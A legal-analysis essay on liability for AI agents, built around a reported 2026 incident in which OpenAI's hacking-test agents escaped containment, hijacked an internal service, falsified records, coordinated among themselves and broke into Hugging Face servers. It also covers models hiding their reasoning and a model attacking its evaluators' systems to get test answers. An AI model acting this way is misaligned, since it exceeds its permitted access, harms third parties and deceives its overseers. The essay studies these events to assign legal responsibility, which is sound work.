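An agent can therefore act intentionally without malice. There is some evidence that this happened at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said that whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. This suggests that the agent wasn't aiming to destroy anything, but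 it is little evidence of respect for the owner, because simulated commands are also a good way for an intruder to find out what it could do.

The test can also correct a company's first explanation. Most of the agents already had the answers that OpenAI first said they were after, so those agents didn't break in to get them. Some agents thought the grader would make an extra check, and trying to satisfy that check explains their behaviour better.

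The law can treat a side effect as intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test identifies what an agent was aiming at, but American civil courts also count consequences that a person knew were substantially certain. If an agent knew that the victim would have to take servers out of service to clean them, a court that looked at the agent's state of mind could find that it intended this too. Similarly, an agent that tries to read a file doesn't aim to do so without permission, since having permission would serve it equally well. But it may know that it lacks permission, and some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they knew this.

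A harder problem is how to describe the outcome. When an agent copies a secret file, it gains the contents and the owner loses the secrecy. If those are two outcomes, the agent intended only the first, but if they are one event described twice, it intended the owner's loss as well. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The formula can't solve it, because whoever builds the model decides which outcomes to list. A judge would probably not accept that an agent, or a person, intended to read a secret but not to end its secrecy.

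### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old civil claim that covers interference with someone else's movable property, including computers. It requires intent but not malice. The claimant must show that the defendant intended to use or interfere with the property, but not that the defendant wished him harm or knew the property was his. A student who rides off on a bicycle she mistakes for her own meets the intent requirement because she intended to use it.

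Bidder's Edge, a company that compared auction prices, ran programs that visited eBay's site about 100,000 times a day after eBay told it to stop. It wanted the prices and had no interest in harming eBay's computers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California still ordered the company to stop, because eBay was likely to succeed in a claim of trespass.

The claimant usually has to show some harm to the property or its use. The California Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former employee, sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers. The emails took up staff time but didn't damage or slow the computers, so Intel lost. Hugging Face would have a better case than Intel, because the agents ran commands on dozens of its servers. It could point to any servers it had to take out of use, though the hours its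 staff spent investigating might not count as harm.

The main dispute would be over intent. Bidder's Edge sent its programs to eBay on purpose, but as far as anyone knows, OpenAI's staff sent nothing to Hugging Face. Only the agents intended to interfere with Hugging Face's servers, so the claim could depend on whose intent the court considered.

| Approach | Where the court looks for intent | Likely result for Hugging Face |
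|---|---|---|
| Staff only | What OpenAI's people wanted or knew | Fails on the published evidence |
| Ayres and Balkin | What a reasonable company would have foreseen | Could succeed, though a negligence claim would be more direct |
| Gervais and Nay | The agents' conduct, attributed to OpenAI if the factors support it | Could succeed, depending on how closely the break-in relates to the task OpenAI set |
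| The forum proposal | The agents' conduct, always treated as OpenAI's | Succeeds if the servers or their use suffered harm |

Gervais and Nay have the best approach to this claim. The intent requirement in trespass exists to separate deliberate interference from accidents, such as tripping over somebody's computer. A break-in lasting more than two days is not an accident of that kind. If the court orders OpenAI to pay for the servers, it is compensating the victim and does not have to find that any engineer meant to break in.

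### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v B2C2

*Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about mispriced trades, is the best-known judgment on whose state of mind counts when software acts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that worked without human involvement. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut its trading software off from outside prices and left few orders on its platform. B2C2's program used a fallback price set for such conditions and sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each when the market rate was about 0.04.

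Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was that the customers on the other side had been mistaken about the price. Under contract law, a mistake like that can undo a deal if the other party knew about it. But both sides had traded through programs, and no human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened.

The majority looked at what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew and expected from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data was thin. He had not expected other traders to deal at that price by mistake, and he had not planned to take advantage of them. B2C2 therefore won on the contract claim.

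Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the court should look beyond the programmer's expectations and consider what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so B2C2 could not keep the profits.

If a court applied the majority's approach to an AI agent, it would examine what the developer's staff knew when they trained the agent and set its task. That is still sensible, but it would leave out most of what happened at Hugging Face. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, whereas nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. The judges also relied on the trading programs being deterministic, meaning they always did the same thing with the same input. Simon Thorley, the trial judge, had left open how the law should treat software that could be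 said to have a mind of its own.

Mance's approach is more useful once a company finds out what its agent has done. If the agent has brought back private data, the company can no longer use its earlier ignorance to justify keeping the data. But a break-in, unlike a trade, can't be reversed, so Hugging Face would recover only part of what it lost.

### LASST v. OpenAI

A Californian court may now have to decide whether an AI agent's knowledge can count as its developer's. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a campaign group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

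Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes much of the complaint. The main claim is under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. The nonprofit, LASST, also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for various kinds of harmful code.

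"Knowingly" is easier to prove than "intentionally", the standard in most federal hacking offences. Under California's Penal Code, it requires only that a defendant know the relevant facts, not that her conduct is illegal. Someone must still know those facts. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the group argues that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face, and also that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

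Plenty of evidence supports the argument about the agents, including that one of them called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". The legal difficulty is that the statute applies to persons, and an agent is not one. LASST would need a judge to accept that a company knows what its agents know, and no settled rule establishes this.

The argument about employees is legally ordinary but needs better facts. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July, and that it restarted the tests two days later. If staff took the tool down because they had seen agents misusing it, they knew that the containment had failed and carried on anyway, which would be strong evidence of recklessness. It would not quite show that they knew the agents were entering Hugging Face, which happened several days later. Law360's *OpenAI Knew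 AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the agents in LASST's account as "running amok" with the company's knowledge, but the test under the statute is whether staff knew about access to somebody else's computers.

LASST owns none of the computers, so it can't sue directly under the computer-access law, which gives that right to owners and lessees who suffer damage or loss. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that break other laws. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, other groups and the public about the break-in.

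*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gives this argument some support. A doctors' group had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that this could be enough for standing, as long as the group was trying to counter a threat to its mission and wasn't just preparing to sue. LASST has fewer hours, and its argument is harder to make because OpenAI can say that briefing people about dangerous technology is work LASST would have done anyway.

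Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Wired that the group went ahead with its suit because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not suing. Hugging Face would easily have had standing and could have claimed damages. Private claimants can't get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so LASST wants an injunction, a court order to stop certain conduct.

LASST's proposed injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If agents broke into another company and no employee knew until afterwards, OpenAI could say it had obeyed the order. LASST has also asked the court to ban unfair business practices more generally. An order governing the testing itself, such as one requiring someone to watch the agents during every hacking test, would be easier to enforce and more likely to prevent harm. Whitmer told Lotz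 that he hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models.

OpenAI agrees that the break-in was "a serious incident" but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". As of early December 2026, there were no reports that a court had ruled on LASST's theory about the agents' knowledge.

### What AB 316 bars

LASST also relies on California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

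If a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian's foot, its maker can't defend itself by saying that the robot chose the route on its own. But the maker still has its other legal defences. It can contest causation with evidence that a thief had tampered with the robot, or foreseeability with evidence that no reasonable person would have expected this kind of accident. It can also try to show that the pedestrian or another company was partly at fault.

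In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) interprets the law as rejecting autonomy as an excuse on its own but leaving open how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. This seems right, and it supports part of LASST's claim. The computer-access law covers anyone who knowingly causes access, and OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents' independence broke the causal link between its test and the break-in.

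Even under AB 316, though, LASST has to prove that someone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. The law bars OpenAI from arguing that the agents did it and the company didn't, but OpenAI can still deny that anyone knew, because that disputes part of LASST's case and isn't a defence. LASST could argue that staff were ignorant only because the agents acted autonomously, so OpenAI would be using the barred defence in different words. That argument is weak because the law expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. It would be strange if OpenAI could try to show that nobody could have foreseen the break-in but not that nobody knew about it.

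California's legislature did not provide that a company knows whatever its AI agents know, so AB 316 matters most in claims that need no particular state of mind, such as negligence. AB 316 also does not quite fit this case, because it concerns harm to the plaintiff, and LASST's own harm is some lost working hours rather than a compromised server.

### Suing over what the company knew about the risk

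California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided the question of what the agents knew when he sued OpenAI in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

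Bonta also uses the word "knowingly", but to allege that OpenAI developed advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring. That is much easier to prove than knowledge of the break-in, because OpenAI has said that it left safeguards off. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer with that record can hardly claim it didn't know such things happened, although it matters how many of those cases came before July.

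His suit comes close to following Ayres and Balkin's recommendation to "keep our focus on the human beings behind it". It also has practical advantages over LASST's, because an attorney general doesn't have to show that he lost money and can seek penalties. His nuisance claim has a precedent in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where a California appeal court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes. To be liable, the companies had to have known that the paint was hazardous, but not which children it would poison.

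On 12 November, four nonprofits, with Whitmer among their lawyers, made a similar argument in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". If a developer says after every incident that it didn't intend what its agent did, it is also building a record that it releases agents it can't control.

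Bonta's approach is good for proving that OpenAI took a known risk, but it wouldn't satisfy a law that requires knowing access.

### Agents' written reasoning as evidence

Any court that considers an agent's intent will want to read the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked. People seldom leave such a detailed record, but it isn't always accurate. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is old now, but OpenAI's agents also falsified some of their records, so there is no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

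The Anthropic result shows that models often leave out their real reasons, so a court should give little weight to the absence of a bad motive in the record. The result casts less doubt on what a model does write down. If an agent writes out a plan to enter a server and then enters it as described, the plan and the conduct support each other. Judges treat people's statements similarly, but they tend to trust a confession because it could harm the speaker, and it isn't obvious that an agent has anything comparable to lose.

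Yao argues that research into the internal workings of neural networks is too undeveloped to serve as proof in court, and that users' intentions are often unclear too, because their instructions leave so much out.

Alternatively, a court can use the interaction log, the step-by-step record of instructions, tool use and actions. It can search the log for the point where the agent departed from its assigned task.

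One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A court could establish from the log that Heyneman had authorised the agent to contact people but not to commit him to a large payment, without needing a theory of what the agent wanted.

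Logs are most reliable when the agent couldn't edit them. Hugging Face's own servers recorded thousands of the intruders' actions, and those records don't depend on what the agents wrote about themselves.

Researchers can also rerun the event with copies of the AI agent, which no court can do with a person. They could give the copies the scoring information at the start and count how many still break in. If almost none do, the original agents probably broke in to get that information. The conditions would have to match the original ones closely, because the instructions and surrounding software strongly affect how often the model attacks. A judge would probably have to order OpenAI to cooperate, because it controls the model.

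### Whether machine intent shifts blame from people

The technology newsletter Platformer agrees with the critics of the coverage of the Hugging Face break-in that attributing intent to models "risks absolving" the people who build them. But it argues that AI companies can be responsible for models they don't fully control, and that the attack demonstrated both their responsibility and their lack of full control.

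When a judge finds that an AI agent intended something, the effect depends on whether the judge attributes that intent to the agent or its developer. If the intent stays with the agent, the victim gets nothing, because the agent has no money and is not a legal person. Attributing it to the developer leaves the developer worse off than before the finding. This is why LASST discusses what the agents knew, and AB 316 prevents a defendant in California from using the agents' independence as a defense.

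Arguing over an agent's intent at trial could still waste a lot of time. Each side would hire experts to dispute the transcripts, and the emails about who approved the test and who ignored the warnings would get less attention. Courts can limit this by considering an agent's intent only where a civil claim requires a deliberate act, as trespass does. When deciding punishment, they should look at what people knew and chose, since an agent's intent is weak evidence of how much punishment anyone at the company deserves.

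## Negligence in developing and testing AI agents

To prove negligence by OpenAI, Hugging Face would have to show that the company was careless, but not that anyone there knew about the break-in. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence also covers what a company does with a model it never sells, and OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the break-in.

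### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. The dog owner with the loose latch is a simple example.

| What the victim must prove | The dog owner | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | She must take reasonable care to protect passers-by | It must take reasonable care to protect people whose computers its agents might reach |
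| Breach | She left the latch loose | It tested its agents less carefully than a reasonable developer would have |
| Causation | A sound latch would have kept the dog in, and a bite is the kind of harm to expect from a loose dog | Reasonable care would have prevented the break-in, and a break-in was the kind of harm to expect |
| Damage | The postman's injury | Hugging Face's losses |

Liability for negligence does not depend on what anyone wanted to happen. If a dog gets out through a gate with a loose latch and bites the postman, its owner is equally liable whether he likes the postman or hates him.

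OpenAI would have trouble denying that it owed some duty of care. According to an article in Lawfare, companies must take reasonable care not to harm the people or property that their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. But judges disagree about how closely to examine foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to her. The dissenting judge thought that the railway owed care to everyone and that a jury should decide whether her injury was too remote.

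*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that most American states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty of care exists, though Arizona, Wisconsin and a few others have stopped. Abungu wants judges to accept in general that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse, and to leave the details of each accident to the jury. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't directly help Hugging Face.

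California, OpenAI's home state, already takes a broad view of foreseeability. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, and another driver hit the truck and died. The state's Supreme Court considered whether stopping beside a freeway tends to cause collisions, rather than whether the truck driver could have foreseen this one. A judge following that approach would consider whether poorly contained hacking tests tend to cause break-ins.

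### When the victim has lost only money

A duty is much harder to establish for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the victim or damage to their property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen carelessly cut a steel factory's power cable while digging up a road. The factory had to pour out the metal in its furnace to keep it from damaging the furnace. The court awarded £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it. It awarded nothing for the £1,767 of profit the factory would have made on four more batches while the power was off, because that loss didn't result from the damage to the metal.

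American courts apply similar limits. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued over lost customers, but the California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. Judges worry that a single careless act can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people.

Hugging Face's losses are hard to classify as either property damage or purely economic loss. The agents took control of servers, but no one has reported broken hardware. Courts disagree about whether tampering with data on a working machine counts as property damage. If it doesn't, Hugging Face might be unable to recover its investigation and cleanup costs in negligence, and would have a stronger claim in trespass to chattels. A customer who lost a day's business because Hugging Face had taken servers offline would have an even weaker negligence claim.

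Ramakrishnan calls one version of this gap the "remedial black-hole problem". Suppose a developer carelessly builds an AI sales agent that cheats a customer out of her savings. A human salesman who did that would have committed fraud. The software cannot commit fraud, and the developer usually has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, so the customer recovers nothing. The law similarly limits claims for emotional distress.

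Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing from the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty would suit break-ins well, and no one would have to decide what the agent intended. The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless. A court would have to extend the duty to cover OpenAI, because OpenAI ran its agents in its own laboratory and did not release them.

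### The Hand formula

The best-known test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. The case arose in January 1944, when a barge broke loose from its pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo. Its attendant had been ashore since the previous day.

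Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the calculation should count only the reduction:

*B* < (*P* without the precaution − *P* with it) × *L*

Suppose a developer is about to run a hacking test with a 4% chance that its agents will escape and do $100 million of damage to other people. For $2 million, the developer could add a second barrier and pay staff to watch the test around the clock, which would cut the chance to 1%.

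(4% − 1%) × $100 million = $3 million

The precaution costs $2 million and prevents an expected loss of $3 million, so leaving it out is careless. Comparing its cost with the full $4 million of expected loss would be a mistake, because the precaution would not prevent $1 million of it.

The result depends heavily on the estimates.

| Change to the example | Expected loss prevented | Is it careless to omit the $2 million precaution? |
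|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | Yes |
| The damage would be $50 million | $1.5 million | No |
| The precaution cuts the chance only to 3% | $1 million | No |
| The chance without the precaution is 10% | $9 million | Yes |

Nobody has reliable figures for how often AI agents escape from tests, and jurors rarely do this arithmetic. The formula is still useful when the burden of a precaution is much smaller or larger than the expected harm. Pausing a test for a few days is a small burden compared with a break-in at another company, even if the break-in is fairly unlikely. Earlier warnings also matter under the formula, because a developer whose agents have just escaped from one test should assume a higher chance that they will escape from the next, which justifies spending more on precautions.

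### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

A developer is negligent only if a reasonable developer would have recognised the risk. OpenAI could call the break-in "unexpected" and "unprecedented", so the main dispute would probably be whether it was foreseeable.

The victim does not have to show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unusual explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child burning himself on a paraffin lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

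OpenAI's lawyers would therefore describe the break-in as narrowly as possible, saying that hundreds of agents had organised themselves and combined previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face's lawyers would say that agents built to hack had escaped and hacked someone.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates that matter most.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What staff knew or did |
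|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed instances of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert led staff to an internal service that agents had taken over | They took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials |
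| 5–6 July | OpenAI put fixes in place | Leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | OpenAI had restarted them two days after finding the compromise |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw | Staff did not connect their agents with Hugging Face until 20 July |

It may be fair to call the May events unexpected, but that word poorly describes the July events, because by then OpenAI had already seen agents go online without permission and take over one of its own systems. Calling the harm unprecedented does not rebut a claim of negligence if this general kind of harm was foreseeable.

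OpenAI's strongest argument is that, on the published evidence, its staff had not yet seen agents break into another company. But the tests asked agents to break into software, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse, so it was easy to foresee that they might break into other companies' systems if they had an internet connection. OpenAI also reports that in May, agents doing other work had used exposed login details belonging to Hugging Face users. Even if staff didn't know this at the time, a court could consider whether a reasonable company would have found out after noticing unauthorised internet access.

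The leaders' lack of awareness would help OpenAI against a criminal charge, but much less against a negligence claim. An employer generally has to pay for harm caused by its employees' carelessness at work, including a careless decision to let a test continue. OpenAI may also have been careless if the people who saw the warnings had no good way to pass them on to its leaders.

Abungu argues that unpredictability should not excuse a developer at all. Developers choose designs that perform well but are hard to understand, then let them act with little supervision, so they should not benefit from surprises that result from those choices. The choice of design is harder than this argument suggests, because nobody knows how to build an equally capable agent whose behavior is fully predictable. But OpenAI could still choose how much freedom to give its agents and whether to monitor them.

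### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This caveat has merit, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how obvious it was beforehand. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), about a quarter of the participants asked to plan ahead thought a city should pay for a flood precaution. Of those told that a flood had happened, more than half judged the city negligent for not taking it. A large company also receives many security alerts that come to nothing. The decision on 27 June should therefore be judged on what the staff could see that day. By 7 July, however, they could tell without hindsight that agents had taken over an internal system.

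The company can also say that it fixed the flaws it had found and that the agents then used one that nobody knew about. If better repairs were the only available precaution, this is a strong defence on causation, since even careful engineers might have missed the new flaw. But Hugging Face could point to other precautions, such as keeping the tests switched off for longer or having someone watch them. The agents got back online on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so someone watching closely would have had about three days to stop them.

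After OpenAI learned of its agents' role, it stopped the hacking test and at first cut its research computers off from all outside networks. American courts generally don't let a victim use later safety measures as proof of negligence, because that would discourage companies from taking them. Courts can allow such evidence if the company claims the measures were impossible.

OpenAI also argues that its tests are useful because developers need to know how well a model can hack before they can design safeguards for it. Courts do consider an activity's value, and under the Hand formula, delaying useful research is part of the burden of taking a precaution. The value of hacking tests justifies running them but does not explain the hurry. Waiting another week would have been a small burden unless it destroyed most of the test's value.

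Even if OpenAI lost on all these points, it could try to reduce the damages by blaming Hugging Face's own security. In California, a jury can reduce an award by the victim's share of the fault. Hugging Face would reply that it had no reason to expect an attack by a customer's AI agents.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view

English lawyers have tried to work out in advance how negligence applies to AI. Lavy and colleagues drafted a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by the senior judge Geoffrey Vos. The statement came out on 7 July 2026, the same day OpenAI resumed its tests. It isn't binding, but a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects it to be highly influential.

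The taskforce concludes that English law needs no special liability regime for AI, and that companies dealing with one another will mostly settle liability by contract. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that careless users and developers of specialised tools are likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm. A developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable if someone else uses it in a way that was unforeseeable or poorly tested.

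The taskforce's statement compares a developer whose customer misuses AI with a knife manufacturer, who generally doesn't have to pay when a criminal stabs someone. A developer would be liable for misuse only in unusual circumstances, such as when the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards. When an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, however, the taskforce considers the developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

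OpenAI would be in a weak position under this approach. It was running the agents itself, so it could not blame a customer's strange use of a general-purpose model. The phrase "acts of the kind in question" also favours a broad view of foreseeability, so the exact route the agents took would matter less. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the statement alongside the Hugging Face break-in and concludes that English courts are unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an answer.

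Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The exception for unforeseeable acts makes this doubtful, because greater freedom can also make an agent's behaviour harder to predict. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops. Liability under the statement is therefore fairly clear when agents misbehave in familiar ways, but much less certain when the misbehaviour is new.

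### Proving carelessness without the developer's records

Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence for a negligence claim, because it had its own server logs and OpenAI later published the dates of its alerts and decisions. A typical victim may not know whose agent did the damage. Once she has identified the developer, she has to show what it did wrong and that a more careful developer would have prevented her loss. The developer holds most of the records she needs to do this.

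Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that even good AI systems make mistakes. A harmful act therefore may not reveal whether the developer was careless. To prove negligence, the stranger the gym assistant removed from a waiting list would need to know how the developer tested the assistant and whether better testing would have caught the problem. Hiring an expert to find out would cost far more than a fitness class.

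In an American lawsuit, a victim can demand the developer's internal documents. Ramakrishnan thinks victims of outrageous behaviour by an AI model will usually find enough evidence this way to reach a jury. But they may accept a low settlement or not sue at all because lawsuits are expensive and uncertain.

Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. An old precedent is *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court thought that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the warehouse owner had to explain. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers similarly seems to suggest carelessness, though the inference would be weaker if careful developers' agents also did this occasionally. A stronger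 version of Ramakrishnan's proposal would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce says that if a defendant failed to keep records, an English court may draw inferences against it or treat the victim's evidence more generously. This gives developers a good reason to keep their agents' logs. Experts could also run simulations to see whether a different safeguard would have prevented the harm.

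Causation can remain uncertain even with complete records. Suppose better monitoring would have stopped 40% of break-ins like the one that cost a victim $1 million. Under the ordinary rule she gets nothing, because her loss would probably have happened anyway. Herbosch suggests borrowing an approach from medical cases, in which a patient can recover damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. The victim would then receive 40% of her loss, or $400,000.

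The taskforce mentions a more generous rule from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and there was no scientific way to show whose asbestos had caused the workers' cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so a company with damaged servers should not count on it. The European Union considered presuming causation once a victim of AI had shown fault and harm, but did not adopt the proposal. The Law Gazette reports that the taskforce also accepts that "liability gaps" may appear when victims try to prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

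### The standard of care while practice is still forming

Judges usually decide what reasonable care requires partly by looking at what others in the same industry do. There are only a few leading AI developers, and their testing methods change every few months. OpenAI might therefore argue that there was no established practice for containing hundreds of cooperating agents.

Following common practice would not settle the matter, because courts can decide that a whole industry is careless. In 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, and very few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that the tugs should have had radios anyway, because radios were cheap and reliable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the same distinction between reasonable practice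 and common practice. It argues that voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may therefore influence negligence cases even though no law requires companies to follow it.

*Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) treats technical standards as evidence of reasonableness in negligence cases, not as a substitute for it. A developer could follow a published checklist and still be careless if its own alerts showed that the checklist wasn't working. Standards can also show what an industry knew at a particular date. If a guide published in 2025 warned about agents escaping from tests, a developer could hardly claim that an escape in 2026 was unforeseeable.

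The standard of care rises as people learn from accidents. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, notes that in late July the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar problem, in which a model taking a hacking test had tried to break into the institute's own testing systems to find answers to an impossible task. That report came too late to show what OpenAI should have known earlier in July. But any developer running a similar test now should expect agents to attack the systems around the test, and a jury may expect barriers and monitoring that seemed optional in June.

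### Risk that reasonable care cannot remove

In the Hand example, the developer that spends $2 million still has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, an expected loss of $1 million. If removing this remaining risk would cost another $5 million, the developer can reasonably decline to spend the money. If its agents then escape, the developer has not been negligent, and the victim bears the whole $100 million loss.

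Porcaro argues that advanced AI should be treated as an ultrahazardous activity, for which a developer must pay for harm however careful it was, because AI poses some risk to computer systems that nobody can fully remove. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence for most cases because it takes account of AI's benefits to people other than its makers and customers. A developer that had to pay for every accident might withhold a useful model, even if its benefits to the public were much greater than the harm. This concern about developers' choices is reasonable, but negligence may leave the owner of the damaged servers without compensation, even if that owner received none of those benefits.

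OpenAI had several warnings and could have kept the tests switched off for longer, so the break-in at Hugging Face is not a good example of a risk that care could not remove. Porcaro's argument will matter more when an agent breaks in somewhere even though its developer watched its agents closely and responded to every alert.

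## Product liability for defective AI systems

A developer that watched its agents closely and responded to every alert would have a good defence to a negligence claim. It could still lose a product liability claim, because the court examines the product's condition instead of its maker's conduct. If the product is defective, the maker must pay for the harm that the defect causes, even if its engineers were careful.

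The leading American case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was shaping wood on a home power tool when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove the manufacturer was careless, because a manufacturer is strictly liable for an injury caused by a defect in "an article he places on the market". The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the people who got hurt could do little to protect themselves.

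### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages home heating. Anna goes away in January and tells it to cut her bill. Her thermostat has a minimum setting that keeps the pipes from freezing. The agent opens a menu meant for installers, switches off the minimum and then turns off the heating. A pipe bursts and does $12,000 of damage to her floors, though nobody at the company wanted this to happen.

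If Anna's copy of the agent had downloaded incompletely and lost its list of forbidden settings, it would have a manufacturing defect, meaning that it differs from its maker's own design. A cracked bottle is the usual example. The maker could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

If every copy of an AI system would have done the same thing, the problem is the design. The American Law Institute defines a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product not reasonably safe.

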